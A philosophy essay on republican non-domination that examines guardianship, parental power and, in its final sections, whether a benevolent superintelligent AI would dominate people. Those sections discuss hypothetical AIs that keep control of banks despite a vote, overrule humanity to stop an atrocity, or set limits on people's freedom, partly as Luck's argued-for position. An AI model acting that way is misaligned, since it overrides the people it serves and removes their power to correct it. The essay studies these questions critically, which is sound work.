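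In *Supported Decision-Making*, McCarthy and Howard give a republican case for support. They begin with Kristina Chew, whose autistic son Charlie speaks very little. Chew has to interpret what he wants, knows that she may be wrong, and fears putting her own voice in place of his. The philosophers Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis would solve this by having a supporter act like an artificial limb, carrying out the person's thinking without adding any of her own. McCarthy and Howard think this demands too much of supporters and undervalues their relationship with the person they help. People often want a particular friend's help because they trust that friend's judgement.

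So they let a supporter contribute ideas, but not commit the person to a decision that has no proper basis in her own outlook. By this they mean her stable attachments, interests and dislikes, which she may have even if she has never put them into words. On their account, a person endorses a decision if:

- the supporter can justify it publicly in terms of her outlook;
- she has had an opportunity to contest both the decision and the supporter's role;
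- nobody can interpret her as contesting it.

She must also have regular chances to say whether she still wants this supporter, and she can refuse him without giving a reason. Doctors, social workers and others should form their own view of what she wants and challenge the supporter if his account doesn't match it.

If Ruth's son were her supporter, he would have to connect the move to a care home with something Ruth cared about, such as her dread of being alone at night, and explain why it mattered more to her than the garden. Saying that the home was safer wouldn't be enough. By contrast, in a 2007 case that McCarthy and Howard describe, an American appeal court held that officials could authorise surgery on people with intellectual disabilities according to their best interests, even though the patients had said clearly what they wanted.

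### Can supporters be trusted?

A supporter can also manipulate the person they help. *Conceptualising 'Undue Influence' in Decision-Making Support for People with Mental Disabilities* observes that if a friend asked you to help her decide about a loan, just giving her the relevant information wouldn't be much help. Good supporters also ask awkward questions and point out risks, and the more they do this, the more they can steer the decision.

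In one respect this is worse than guardianship. If Ruth's guardian sells her house, a court knows who sold it and can ask him why, but if her supporter talks her into selling it, the decision looks like her own. McCarthy and Howard's public justification helps, since the son would have to explain himself to someone outside the family. But they also think that a social worker who disagrees with him about what Ruth wants has some obligation to defer to him. This weakens the check when it is most needed, and it would be safer to let someone independent decide.

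Some people cannot express a will. A man in a coma can't contest anything, so requiring that nobody can interpret him as contesting a decision protects him no better than the new test in Britain protects a silent resident. If his family remember what he cared about, they can still justify a decision in terms of his outlook. If nobody ever knew, someone has to choose for him, and that person holds the power even if we call them a supporter. McCarthy and Howard mainly have in mind people whose behaviour gives clear signs of an outlook. Even Michael Bach and Lana Kerzner, Canadian critics of capacity tests whom O'Shea discusses, allow decisions in a person's best interests when she falls below a minimum threshold of agency.

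The harder disagreement is about people who, like E, express a wish that may kill them. Opponents of guardianship say that disabled people should have the same freedom as others to make mistakes. Its defenders fear that this freedom will leave people to neglect themselves or be exploited when they are most vulnerable. Republicans can accept interference that is properly controlled, so they needn't choose between abolishing guardianship and leaving it as it is. They can require that people be offered support first, that others overrule them only as a last resort, and that anyone who does so justify it to someone independent.

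### Choosing a guardian in advance

Unlike small children, adults can protect themselves by planning ahead. While Ruth still had capacity, she could have chosen who would decide for her later and what instructions they should follow. English law lets people do this through a lasting power of attorney. O'Shea calls such planning self-authorisation and recommends giving it a stronger legal basis.

Choosing a guardian in advance resembles Andrea's arrangement with Bob, who keeps the key to her alcohol cupboard because she told him to. If, at seventy, Ruth had chosen her daughter as her guardian and written that she would accept a care home once she became a danger to her neighbours, her daughter would be carrying out Ruth's own decision. But Andrea can get her key back at a day's notice. By seventy-nine, Ruth may no longer have the capacity to cancel her instructions, so she has less control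 over her daughter than Andrea has over Bob. Somebody should check that the daughter is following the instructions, and ask whether they still make sense for a woman who now cries whenever anyone mentions moving.

MIG may never have had the legal capacity to make such a plan. People with lifelong disabilities depend more on support and on checks that others set up for them.

### Which defences of parents work for guardians?

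The argument from development usually fails here. Ruth's dementia will get worse, so her son can't say that he is preparing her for independence. The argument can work for a man recovering from a brain injury, or a young woman with a learning disability who is learning to handle money. Their guardians' powers, like parents' powers, should shrink as they become more capable. But an American adult under guardianship usually has to go to court to regain their freedom, while children gain theirs on a birthday without having to prove anything. The law could instead let every guardianship order lapse after a fixed time unless the guardian showed that the person still needed it.

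Brooks's argument that children will one day help to set the rules for parents also applies differently to guardians of adults. Ruth probably won't recover enough to campaign for better guardianship law, but she had fifty years in which to do so. Younger citizens have a selfish reason to set fair limits on guardians, because any of them might develop dementia. These points offer little protection to MIG, who has a lifelong disability that most voters will never have.

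The appeal to interests still works, but it must give the person's own view of her interests more weight than it gives a toddler's. On Gheaus's principle, Ruth's view counts if she can express it now or could before she fell ill. If she would rather take some risks at home than be safe somewhere she hates, a guardian who considered only her safety would be treating her like a three-year-old. Under English law, anyone deciding in Ruth's best interests must consider her past and present wishes but need not follow them, so her son could listen carefully and still lawfully overrule her.

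Whether guardians dominate the adults they decide for therefore depends largely on oversight, and guardians have a weaker case than parents for being exempt from it. Gheaus's argument that intimacy requires some unmonitored discretion may also apply to a daughter who cares for her mother at home. It is much less convincing for a professional who manages the affairs of forty strangers, or for a care home, where staff already work in front of one another. O'Shea warns that oversight can go too far, because time that support workers spend writing reports is time they can't spend helping people.

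If Ruth's son became her guardian, an independent visitor could see her alone several times a year, even if she had not complained. The visitor could take the case to court if she seemed unhappy or if her son had ignored what she used to care about. He would then have to give reasons for selling the house. He could still make small daily decisions unchecked, such as whether she had her tea before or after the news.

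## Does the case of parents show that the non-domination standard condemns too much?

Ruth's son would keep some unchecked power over her even if an independent visitor came every month, and Maya's parents would keep some over Maya even if the state adopted every reform that Gheaus proposes. Republicans can take this as a reason to keep reducing such power, while critics can take it as a sign that the non-domination standard is flawed, since even the best parents fail it.

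The critic's argument goes like this:

1. If the non-domination standard is correct, anyone with unchecked power over another person holds illegitimate power.
2. Ordinary parents have unchecked power over their children.
3. Ordinary parents do not hold illegitimate power.
4. So the non-domination standard is not correct.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so republicans have to reject one of them or give up the standard.

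According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most common objection to republican accounts of domination is that they count too much as domination. Critics mention the gentle giant who could flatten his neighbours, the charmer who could talk a gullible friend out of her savings, and the nurse who could infect a wound instead of cleaning it. If domination is that common, it hardly seems worth complaining about. Republicans can reasonably reply that domination depends on what people can do without being punished, and that the giant and the nurse would probably go to prison. This reply is less useful for parents because the law gives them much of their power, and nobody would prosecute Maya's parents, for example, for ending the Saturday visits.

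### What a false alarm costs

The republican standard is useful for detecting illegitimate power because it lets people object to a power before anyone gets hurt, without having to find out whether its holder is kind.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 2,000 people in a town have unchecked power over somebody else. Of these, 1,900 are ordinary parents, and 100 are employers, landlords and husbands who shouldn't have such power. An inspector who applied the non-domination standard would find all 100, but 95 per cent of the people on her list would be ordinary parents. She would need some other way to tell the two groups apart.

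A husband who controlled all his wife's money could defend himself by saying that he had no more power over her than any mother has over her son, and that nobody calls mothers tyrants. Filmer defended kings in much the same way.

### Exempting children

Republicans could say their standard applies only to adults. This would clear Maya's parents of domination, but it would also clear the Roman father who could lawfully kill his son, and it would leave out a fifteen-year-old who knows what she wants.

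The political theorist Allyn Fives gives another reason to apply the standard to children. In *Paternalism and moral conflict* (2018), he argues that people can exercise paternalistic power only over someone who is capable of agency and therefore has rights to liberty. If he is right, the fact that parents have to overrule a child is evidence that she has a liberty they can infringe.

Exemptions also tend to spread. Just after exempting children from his principle of liberty in *On Liberty*, Mill exempts "backward states of society", whose people he compares to minors. He thought despotism was a legitimate way to govern them if the despot aimed at their improvement and achieved it. Mill worked for the East India Company for thirty-five years. Anyone who decides which people can't yet govern themselves can use such an exemption to justify ruling them.

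### Calling the power authorised

Brooks keeps children within the theory by treating parents' power as authorised by the citizens who control its limits. The drawback is that republicans then have no grounds to object to the father who lawfully sent his son to boarding school out of spite.

Republicans wouldn't accept this defence from a husband under the old law of marriage. He too stayed within limits that citizens had set, but they would answer that his wife had no say in setting them. The same answer applies here, because the boy had no say either.

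### Raising a question and giving a verdict

Republicans could also accept that parents dominate their children but hold that the arrangement may still be justified. Gheaus takes this view when she calls domination pro tanto objectionable, meaning that it always counts against an arrangement but other reasons can outweigh it.

On this view, the critic's first premise is false. Unchecked power over a person shows only that someone owes that person a justification, not that the power's holder is illegitimate. Cutting someone open with a knife also needs a justification. Surgeons nearly always have one, so we don't take surgery to refute the rule against stabbing.

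Philosophers who disagree about much else accept this weaker premise. Brighouse and Swift say that authority over people who haven't consented to it is problematic on its face and needs justification. Gheaus argues in her 2017 article that children's full moral status creates a strong presumption against anyone's claim to power over them.

Fives goes further, holding that paternalism towards a child is a prima facie wrong even when it is justified overall, and even when the child isn't competent to decide. On this view, parents who have given a good justification for their power may still owe the child something, because their power involved a wrong that something else outweighed. If their power had only needed a justification, giving one would have been enough.

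Maya's parents may have had excellent reasons for choosing the school across town, but she lost the daily company of her best friend. They seem to owe her an explanation, and perhaps lifts to the friend's house at weekends. It is much harder to say what a father owes a two-year-old after zipping up the child's coat against the snow. Fives's view fits the choice of school better than the zipping of the coat, probably because the school mattered much more to Maya than the coat did to the two-year-old.

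Fives is a pluralist. He thinks that liberty and welfare both matter, that they sometimes conflict, and that no theory has shown which should take priority in general. In an interview for The Irish Times' *Unthinkable*, he suggests judging parents' power as we judge a state's, by whether it is legally valid, has the consent of the people under it, and is morally justified. A caste system could be legal and have public support but still be unjustifiable. He accepts that children don't choose their families, but points out that most adults don't choose their country either, and says parents can seek a child's consent in meaningful ways. A six-year-old's consent is much weaker evidence than an adult's, though, because she may agree to almost anything that people she loves suggest.

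Republicans such as Rainer Forst, who treat non-domination as an absolute constraint, can't accept any of this.

### What a justification has to cover

There is an obvious danger in letting people justify their power, which is that everyone will claim to have a justification. A slave-owner could say that his slaves would starve without him. Republicans therefore have to ask him, and anyone else with unchecked power over another person, at least four questions:

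- **Is the power needed?** It has to be needed for the sake of the person under it. According to *Political Parenthood*, a community can ensure justice for children only by giving a few intimate caregivers broad control over them. That may be true, but it doesn't justify every power that parents now have.
- **Is it temporary?** It should end at a time that the holder doesn't choose.
- **Could a less dominating arrangement do as well?** If the person could manage with help, or if the holder could do the job with less power, the holder should have less.
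- **Who can remove the holder?** It matters who can do it, on what grounds, and how long the person would have to wait.

The answers differ a good deal from case to case, and even between two powers that the same parents hold.

| Power | Needed? | Temporary? | Could a less dominating arrangement do as well? | Who can remove the holder? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A kind master's power over his slaves | No | No | Yes, he could free them | Nobody |
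| Parents' power to run a six-year-old's daily life | Yes | Yes | Only in part, by involving other adults | A court, if they seriously mistreat her |
| Parents' power to stop her seeing her nanny for any reason | No | Yes | Yes, they could keep the power to stop harmful visits | Nobody, if this is all they have done |
| A son's power, as guardian, to decide where his mother lives | Perhaps | Not unless the order lapses | Perhaps, if she could decide with support | A court, if someone brings a case |

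Nobody should add these answers into a single score, because a power that nobody needs is unjustified even if it lasts only a week. A power that will probably never end, such as that of MIG's carers, may still be justified, but then it is especially important that somebody outside can remove the carers.

Someone other than the holder of the power also has to judge the answers and be able to act on them. In 1920 the League of Nations put South Africa in charge of South West Africa, now Namibia. The League's Covenant said such territories were inhabited by "peoples not yet able to stand by themselves" and called their welfare a sacred trust. On paper, South Africa had power that the inhabitants needed for their own good, and "yet" implied that this power would end. South Africa instead extended apartheid to the territory. The United Nations ended the mandate in 1966, but nobody made South Africa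 leave, and Namibia became independent only in 1990.

### Replacing the standard

Other critics would change the definition of domination so that it excludes ordinary parents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two such proposals by feminist philosophers. Marilyn Friedman suggests that only actual or attempted arbitrary interference counts as domination, and Eva Kittay suggests that a carer's greater power becomes domination only when the carer abuses it. Under these definitions Maya's parents would not be dominating her, but the kind master would not be dominating anyone either. And as Victoria Costa points out, a wife who avoids her husband's interference by flattering him or keeping out of his way would no longer count as dominated.

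Dorothea Gädeke ties domination to the unequal status that a society gives people. Suppose a man who has just escaped slavery robs an elderly slave-owner. The robber briefly has the owner at his mercy, but it would be odd to say he dominates him when law and custom are entirely on the owner's side. This account avoids counting muggers and gentle giants as dominators. But it makes the problem of parents worse, because society authorises parents and expects children to obey them.

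Niko Kolodny, an American philosopher, proposes a more thorough replacement in *The Pecking Order* (2023). He thinks people object to slavery and caste because these make one person another's inferior, a relation he calls subordination. In his view, republicans have mistaken this for an objection to being exposed to someone's will.

In "Domination and Subordination", a paper written for a seminar in September 2026, Pettit sets out Kolodny's theory and replies to it. As Pettit describes it, you can be subordinate to someone because you are in their power, because they have more power than you over other people, or because they are more highly regarded for no good reason. You also have to be aware of the difference in some way. The stronger person might use the power or welcome having it, or you might submit to it by fearing it or by feeling grateful when they don't use it. Even then, the relation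 may not be objectionable if something tempers it. It might be brief, limited to one part of life, easy to leave, or combined with a deeper equality between the two of you.

Kolodny thinks republicans must find domination everywhere, since other people could always join together and overpower you. Pettit answers that a group that might form has no power yet. Drivers can collectively avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but they have no shared plan for attacking cyclists, so cyclists don't live at the mercy of drivers as a group. This is a good reply to the worry about crowds, but it doesn't resolve the case of parents.

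Pettit's other main reply concerns Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, in which law and custom give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. Pettit says that if the problem were subordination, it could be solved without changing the law. It would be enough for Torvald to be entirely well-meaning, and perhaps to regret his power. Nora could also end her subordination by refusing to submit, and would have herself to blame if she didn't.

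This argument is too hasty. As Pettit himself describes Kolodny's theory, one person is inferior to another if the stronger person uses or welcomes the power, or if the weaker one submits to it. Nora would therefore still be inferior if Torvald showed her goodwill and she was grateful for it, or if she defied him and he went on giving her orders. But Pettit only needs a couple in which the husband never uses or welcomes his power and the wife never thinks about it. She would not be inferior in Kolodny's sense, even though her husband could ruin her at any time.

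### A child who is both dependent and subordinate

Maya depends on her parents and ranks below them, and by Kolodny's conditions she is plainly subordinate. Her parents use their power every day, and she is sometimes afraid of it and sometimes grateful for it. Little tempers that power, since it lasts for years, covers nearly everything she does, and belongs to people she can't leave. Perhaps a deeper equality tempers it, if her parents treat her as someone who matters as much as they do. If that isn't enough, ordinary parents fail Kolodny's standard too, and he faces the same objection as the republicans. He could reply that childhood is not a caste because everyone grows out of it, but republicans can say the same about domination.

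Maya's newborn brother is in a different position, because he depends on his parents completely but can't be aware of anyone's power. On Pettit's reading of the theory, he therefore isn't subordinate to them, and wouldn't be even if his father had a Roman father's power to kill him. The baby can't feel inferior, so that feeling can't be what is wrong with the power.

Kolodny has still noticed something that republicans tend to miss, which is that a person with power over someone can add a humiliation that the power alone doesn't involve. Suppose two fathers have the same control over their daughters' pocket money. One hands it over every Friday, but the other makes his daughter ask nicely, tell him how generous he is, and wait. The second father could stop humiliating her this evening without any change in the law. If he could also forbid her to see her grandmother, his good behaviour wouldn't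 remove that power, and somebody else would have to limit it. Republicans can accept both the complaint about humiliation and the complaint about power. Pettit himself concludes that non-domination and non-subordination are different ideals, each with its own attractions.

### Being vulnerable to people you love

Brennan and Lomasky, liberal critics of republicanism, deny that vulnerability in close relationships is a flaw. Anyone who loves other people can probably be hurt by them. If Brennan and Lomasky are right, Gheaus concedes too much when she calls the domination that remains in a good upbringing regrettable.

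Humphries (2018), in *Intimacy, Autonomy and (Non) Domination*, considers a similar problem about adult couples. Alice has to give up either a job she has long wanted or her partner, Bryony. Bryony has done nothing wrong, but Alice faces this painful choice only because she loves her. Each woman can affect the other's life in this way. Humphries argues that this need not mean they dominate each other, because the vulnerability that matters is being systematically open to unjust interference without effective recourse. A healthy relationship doesn't put anyone in that position, though many relationships will if the society around them is already unequal.

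This is reassuring about Alice, who could leave Bryony, however much it hurt, but less so about Maya, who can't leave her parents and has nobody to appeal to about the nanny.

Brennan and Lomasky seem right about Maya's mother's power to hurt her feelings, which comes with being close to her. But her mother can also send the nanny away for good, and she could love Maya just as well without that power. Gheaus ends "Republican Families?" by saying that someone needs to explain when non-domination is desirable, and why only then. Part of the explanation may be that non-domination is desirable wherever a relationship would be at least as good without the power.

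### The least costly response

The most convincing response is to treat unchecked power as something its holder has to justify. Republicans who accept this can say that a kind master's slaves are unfree, that Maya's parents don't wrong her by being in charge of her, and that the law should still take away some of their powers. If republicans exempted children from the standard, they could not object to those powers. If they instead counted any power the law allows as authorised, they could object only to parents who broke the law. Kolodny's standard adds a useful complaint about humiliation, but he would also have to weigh whether parents' power is justified before acquitting ordinary parents.

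The drawback is that finding unchecked power no longer settles whether it is legitimate. The inspector with 2,000 names on her list still has to visit people and question them, and some will lie. But a husband who controls his wife's money can no longer defend himself by pointing out that mothers hold unchecked power too. A mother can say that her son is four, can't yet manage without her, and will leave her power when he grows up, whereas the husband has to explain why a grown woman needs him to hold her money.

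## Would a benevolent AI with power over adults dominate them?

That husband seems to have no good answer. An artificial intelligence (AI) might seem to have a better one, since it could be far wiser than any husband and might want only what is good for her. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, warned that if computers got control, people might never get it back and would survive at the computers' sufferance. He added, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

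The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023) that even the lucky pets would be slaves. He is writing about superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. Many people who worry about superintelligence have concentrated on making it friendly, so that it would care about human welfare. Sparrow thinks this misses the point, for much the same reason that republicans are unimpressed by kind masters:

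1. Anyone who can interfere in your choices at will dominates you, whether or not they do it.
2. A superintelligent AI could interfere in our choices at will.
3. Making the AI friendly would not remove this ability.
4. So even a friendly superintelligent AI would dominate us.

Suppose a friendly AI ran a country's banks, hospitals and power stations, and nobody could switch it off. Maya's aunt Clara, who is forty-five, wants to leave a secure job and borrow money to open a restaurant. The AI expects the restaurant to fail and could block the loan, but it lets her go ahead. On Sparrow's view, Clara opens her restaurant only because the AI allows it.

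Sparrow assumes, without trying to prove it, that a superintelligent AI would have this much power. He takes the assumption from the people he is criticising, who worry about the AI's motives because they think it could outwit any attempt to control it. Someone who expects engineers to keep control needn't accept his conclusion. Sparrow has no firm opinion on whether superintelligence is likely, but he says anyone who thinks research might produce it has strong reason to stop the research.

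When an institution dominates people, republicans can narrow its mandate or replace its officials. Legislators sometimes change what a central bank is for, for example. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that such reforms can't remove domination that comes from the gap in ability itself, and that a legal right to overrule the AI is useless if nobody can exercise it. This is partly true by definition, because Rost calls the gap "radical" only once overseers can no longer judge the AI well enough for the usual controls to work. Being more intelligent than other people isn't enough to dominate them, since a brilliant prisoner is still in her guards' power. The AI in Clara's country has so much power partly because people put it in charge of the banks.

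### What is wrong with being a pet?

Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak said in 2015 that people would want to be the family pet and have someone take care of them all the time. Many dogs live very well, but their owners can still sell them, neuter them and, in many countries, have a healthy one put down. Pettit similarly argues that a horse isn't free when its rider lets it wander wherever it likes, because the rider still holds the reins.

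The comparison with pets doesn't fit Clara perfectly. Most pet dogs would fare badly without an owner, so the owner is a little like the parent of a child who will never grow up. Clara has run her own life for decades, and in this respect she is more like a slave, who could also manage well without a master. But the pet comparison better captures the gap in ability, since a superintelligence would exceed us by more than any slave-owner ever exceeded his slaves.

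The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines an even larger gap, asking how anyone could have aligned humans with ants in a way that would count as a success from the ants' point of view. He sketches several answers as imaginary memoirs by such humans and finds none completely satisfactory. If he is right, it may be hard even to say what a kind superintelligence would do for us, let alone build one.

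### Acting in our interests, and asking us first

Sparrow considers three ways a friendly AI might avoid dominating people. One is to interfere only when this is in their interests. He replies that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. If the AI blocked Clara's loan, it might save her from bankruptcy, but she is a competent adult and her own view of her interests would have made no difference.

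The AI might instead ask people what they wanted and then find the best way to bring it about, an approach Sparrow associates with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. It would then resemble the officials who carry out laws more than the legislators who make them. Sparrow admits that this comparison has some merit, but he says that power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason". By this he means that those in power must justify what they do in terms that people accept, and that people must be able to stop it if they aren't convinced. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligence in the way that citizens can ultimately overthrow a government.

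Suppose nine in ten citizens voted to take the banks away from the AI, and it thanked them for their views, explained why they would regret the change, and kept the banks. The vote would give them no more control than Maya had when her parents heard her out about the school. Even if the AI gave the banks back, it would do so only because it was willing to.

Overthrowing a government is an extreme remedy, and most republicans put more trust in courts and elections. Sparrow's point applies to those too. A prime minister has to take a lost election seriously because soldiers and civil servants would soon stop obeying her if she ignored it, but an AI that could run the country without anyone's cooperation could ignore the result.

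### Looking an AI in the eye

Sparrow also applies Pettit's "eyeball test" of whether people can look one another in the eye. He says that an AI is unlikely to have eyes, and that staring into its security cameras won't reassure anyone that it regards them as an equal. He expects that people would try to please it, as cats and dogs try to please whoever feeds them, and would find it hard to make plans while wondering how it would react.

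Sparrow treats the test partly as a guide to how people feel, assuming that they usually judge their relationships accurately. That is risky here, because people who grew up with a friendly AI might feel at ease with it. In "Domination and Subordination", Pettit says that the test is whether another's power gives someone good reason for fear or deference, whatever they actually feel. A timid person can be afraid of someone who has no power over her, and a brave one can defy someone who has a great deal. So Clara could be completely relaxed about the AI and still fail the test.

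It is less clear that Clara would have a reason to please the AI. People flatter a boss because it might work, but Clara would have no reason to try if she knew flattery would not affect the AI's decision about her loan. Sparrow's prediction that people would behave like eager pets therefore applies best to an AI with moods or favourites. An impartial AI might never make anyone grovel, but Clara would still need its approval to get the loan.

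### Can a machine dominate anyone?

Republicans usually hold that only an agent can dominate, so the weather, for example, can't. As Hamilton (2025) explains in *Digital Domination*, Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram use this idea to defend government by algorithm. They argue that algorithms can't dominate us because algorithms have no will of their own, and that handing decisions to them would free us from officials who are biased, proud or hungry.

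Even if ordinary software has no will, the company that uses it does, so the complaint of domination mostly shifts to the company. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions warehouse and delivery workers whose workloads and hours depend on an algorithm they cannot challenge. Sparks and Jayaram accept part of this point, since they say that when a bank uses an algorithm to decide on loans, its customers must be able to challenge the results.

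A friendly superintelligence can't be cleared of domination so easily, because a system that cares about people and makes plans for them has something very like a will. If it had no will, Clara would want to know who was directing it. If nobody was, she would depend on it more as people depend on the weather, which may not count as domination but would be little better for her.

### Could an AI be unable to want to harm us?

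The remaining option is to build an AI that would never want to harm people. As Goldwater explains, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think that how unfree a kind master's slave is depends on how probable interference is, while Pettit thinks the slave is unfree simply because he is a slave. On Carter and Kramer's view, an AI might take away hardly any freedom, but it would have to be very reliable. If, hypothetically, the AI had a 1 per cent chance of turning against people each year, the chance that it would do so within fifty years would be about 40 per cent.

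Sparrow first responds that even an AI guaranteed never to want to harm us could do so if it did want to. He relies on what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the robustness requirement, the idea that freedom means being protected even if others decided to interfere with you. Sparrow concedes that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits.

The response seems too quick if the AI really could not want to harm anyone. A man might own a knife but be so terrified of blood that he could never bring himself to cut another person. He would succeed if he tried, but he can't try, and it would be odd to say that his neighbours are at his mercy. Sparrow later accepts something close to this, saying that human freedom would survive if the AI could not act against humanity's interests, presumably because its design prevented it from wanting to.

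Sparrow doubts that this will help. He is unsure whether something with such limits would be a genuine agent, or whether anyone could impose them on a superintelligence. Making the AI's motives unchangeable could also make mistakes permanent, if its idea of our interests differed from ours. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, answers the doubt about agency by pointing out that you are presumably unable to form a real desire to torture a child for fun, yet you are still an agent. This is a good answer, but it doesn't address Sparrow's other two doubts.

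A check can be inside the thing it restrains. A speed limiter is part of the lorry, but it restrains the driver because someone else fitted it, the driver can't remove it, and an inspector can test it. Fixed motives could restrain an AI in the same way, provided people could test them and the AI couldn't alter them. Whoever installed the motives would also need watching. If a single company could rewrite them whenever it liked, Clara would be in that company's power.

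Much also depends on the AI's motives. An AI that could only want what was best for Clara might well block her loan. If it were instead unable to want to overrule a competent adult about her own life, it would have to leave the decision to her. That would protect her freedom much better, but only because the AI would no longer have a guardian's power over her.

Rost also raises the possibility that a superintelligent AI might choose to be corrigible, which is AI researchers' term for letting people correct it or shut it down. It might do so because it could govern better if people trusted it. From a republican point of view, though, this is a weaker protection than fixed motives, since an AI that accepted limits because of its own reasoning could later change its mind.

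Fixing an AI's motives might also wrong the AI. Schwitzgebel (2025) argues in *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)* that designing AI persons who wanted nothing more than to serve us would be ethically equivalent to creating a race of slaves, however delighted they were to serve. This applies only to an AI that is a person. But republicans can't dismiss the argument by saying that the AI would be happy, because they have never accepted that a contented slave is free.

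### Would it be bad for God to exist?

Luck thinks Sparrow's argument proves too much, but shows why it matters by comparing the decision to build a superintelligence with the decision to board a plane. Most of us fly even though the plane might crash, because it will probably arrive safely. Nobody would board if the best possible outcome were a hijacking that everyone survived. If living under a friendly AI is like that hijacking, we can refuse to build one without working out the odds of anything worse.

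Luck then puts God in the AI's place. To avoid relying on any particular religion, Luck borrows the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. Swinburne thinks that God's goodness follows from this, because such a being would know which action was best and nothing irrational would prevent God from doing it. Even if God never intervened in the world, God could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could overthrow God or look God in the eye as an equal. So if a friendly AI would dominate us, God would too, and by Sparrow's reasoning we should want God not to exist, even if we believe that God does.

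Luck expects many people to find this hard to accept, including some who don't believe in God but would like to. Others accept it gladly. The philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote in *The Last Word* (1997) that he hoped there was no God and didn't want the universe to be like that. Locke took almost the opposite view, calling human beings God's property, "made to last during his, not one another's pleasure". He inferred that people were not made for one another's use, so a believer can accept God as a master and still be suspicious of anyone else who seeks that role.

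God also differs from an AI in two relevant ways. Swinburne's God couldn't fail to be good, whereas an AI would be good only if its builders had succeeded in making it so. And some people will decide whether to build a superintelligence, whereas nobody decides whether God exists. If they build one, they will put everyone else in its power, and Clara could reasonably complain to them about that even if she had no complaint about God.

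Luck adds that it would be suspect to wish that no benevolent and immensely advanced alien civilisation existed, merely because it could interfere with us if it chose. That is true, but one can object to being in somebody's power without wishing them out of existence. A tenant who resents her landlord's power over her wants better housing law and need not wish the landlord dead. An AI that nobody has built yet is different, because declining to build it is one way to avoid being in its power, and doing so harms no one who already exists.

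Luck also finds some encouragement in Pettit, who wondered in 1997 whether only god-like or machine-like creatures could sustain the republic he had described. This is weak support for a friendly AI ruler, because citizens in Pettit's republic can challenge whatever the government does, and so could challenge a government run by his incorruptible machines.

### The AI that prevents an atrocity

Luck's main positive argument compares two possible futures. In both, people use a friendly AI to transform themselves, and they gradually become decadent, greedy and afraid of losing what they have. They decide to attack every alien civilisation that might one day threaten them. In one future, the AI can't act against humanity's interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the other, the AI can, and it stops the attack.

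The future in which the AI stops the attack is better. Luck concludes that we should want an AI that never acts against our interests for the wrong reasons, rather than one that never acts against them at all.

The example is a serious difficulty for anyone who thinks that nothing could justify domination, but it shows only that some things are worse than being dominated. A patient who loses a leg to save her life is better off overall, but she has still lost a leg. Luck partly agrees, writing of "the loss of freedom that might result". Elsewhere, however, Luck claims that if a friendly AI turned out to be bad, this wouldn't be because it left us less free, as long as it was the right kind of agent. The example doesn't support this stronger claim, since the people in the better future have lost something valuable, even though they deserved to lose it.

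The example also justifies less power than it seems to. The AI stops people from slaughtering others, which hardly any theory of freedom gives them a right to do. It doesn't follow that the AI should be able to stop Clara from risking her own savings. Luck partly recognises this, saying that it would be right to stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette, but not worth restricting parents' freedom to prevent a slightly harsh scolding. But Luck lets the AI judge where the line falls, arguing that a superintelligence would see it more clearly than we do.

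People could also try to give an AI only this power. While they were still decent, they might instruct it to prevent wars of conquest, and agree that they could cancel the instruction only after ten years' notice. This would resemble Andrea giving Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard. The AI could then stop a sudden attack without dominating them, provided they could enforce the cancellation. If they had to rely on the AI to honour it, they would be back in its power.

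### Optimal freedom

Luck proposes that we should want optimal freedom, meaning as much freedom as we can have while leaving a good enough agent able to stop us when that is right. To make this seem less strange, Luck appeals to Gheaus's argument that children are better off with some domination than without the intimacy that depends on it. If loving parents may dominate a child, then domination is sometimes acceptable.

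Gheaus's argument supports Luck less than this suggests, because she defends domination for the sake of the children subject to it, who would lose something they need without it. In Luck's example, the people under the AI's power lose and others benefit. Gheaus also wants the law to remove every power over a child that doesn't benefit the child. Under Luck's proposal, the AI would decide how much freedom people should have. Gheaus would want to restrain a father who set the limits of his own power in this way.

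Luck says that children are vulnerable in ways that adults aren't, and that this may make it permissible to dominate children benevolently but not adults. In a footnote, Luck notes that someone could argue that humanity is too immature to govern itself, but doesn't make the argument. This is wise, since rulers have often said the same about the people they ruled. But without that argument, the example of parents shows only that some domination is permissible, and gives no reason to think that an AI's domination of Clara would be.

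Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024) reply to Luck in *There is no "AI" in "Freedom" or in "God"* that the idea of being rightly dominated by an AI is highly problematic if we understand how the AI works, and even more so if we don't. The second case is more worrying because Luck's proposal depends on the AI being the right kind of agent, and people who couldn't understand it would have to take this on trust. Luck admits to not being particularly confident that a friendly AI would be such an agent. If it wasn't, Clara and everyone else would find out only after they had lost the power to do anything about it.

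## Do the defences of parental power extend to an AI guardian?

Six-year-olds also have to trust their guardians. Clara's niece Maya can't tell whether her parents understand measles, and she couldn't dismiss them if they didn't, yet most people think it is acceptable for them to run much of her life. If the arguments that defend her parents' power also apply to a friendly AI, Clara has no more to complain about than Maya does.

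Suppose the AI in Clara's country had a guardian's power over every adult and could decide where they lived, how they spent their money and what medical treatment they had. It means well and is usually right. The main defences of parental power apply to it roughly as follows.

| Defence | Maya's parents | An AI guardian of adults |
|---|---|---|
| The power leads to independence | Maya will probably catch up with them | Clara is already independent, and the AI may pull further ahead |
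| The power serves the person's interests | Maya can't yet judge many of her interests | The AI may judge Clara's interests better, but she has authority over them |
| Other people oversee it | Courts can overrule her parents | Weaker people would have to oversee a stronger AI |
| Several carers share it | A godmother can help Maya if her parents don't | Other AIs might check this one or collude with it |

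### Clara has already grown up

Parents' power can end because children become more capable. By the time Maya is twenty, she will probably understand a contract about as well as her mother, whose own understanding won't have improved much. Clara is forty-five and won't become superintelligent, but engineers, or the AI itself, may keep improving the AI. If the gap between Clara and the AI justified its power over her, that justification would grow stronger as the AI improved.

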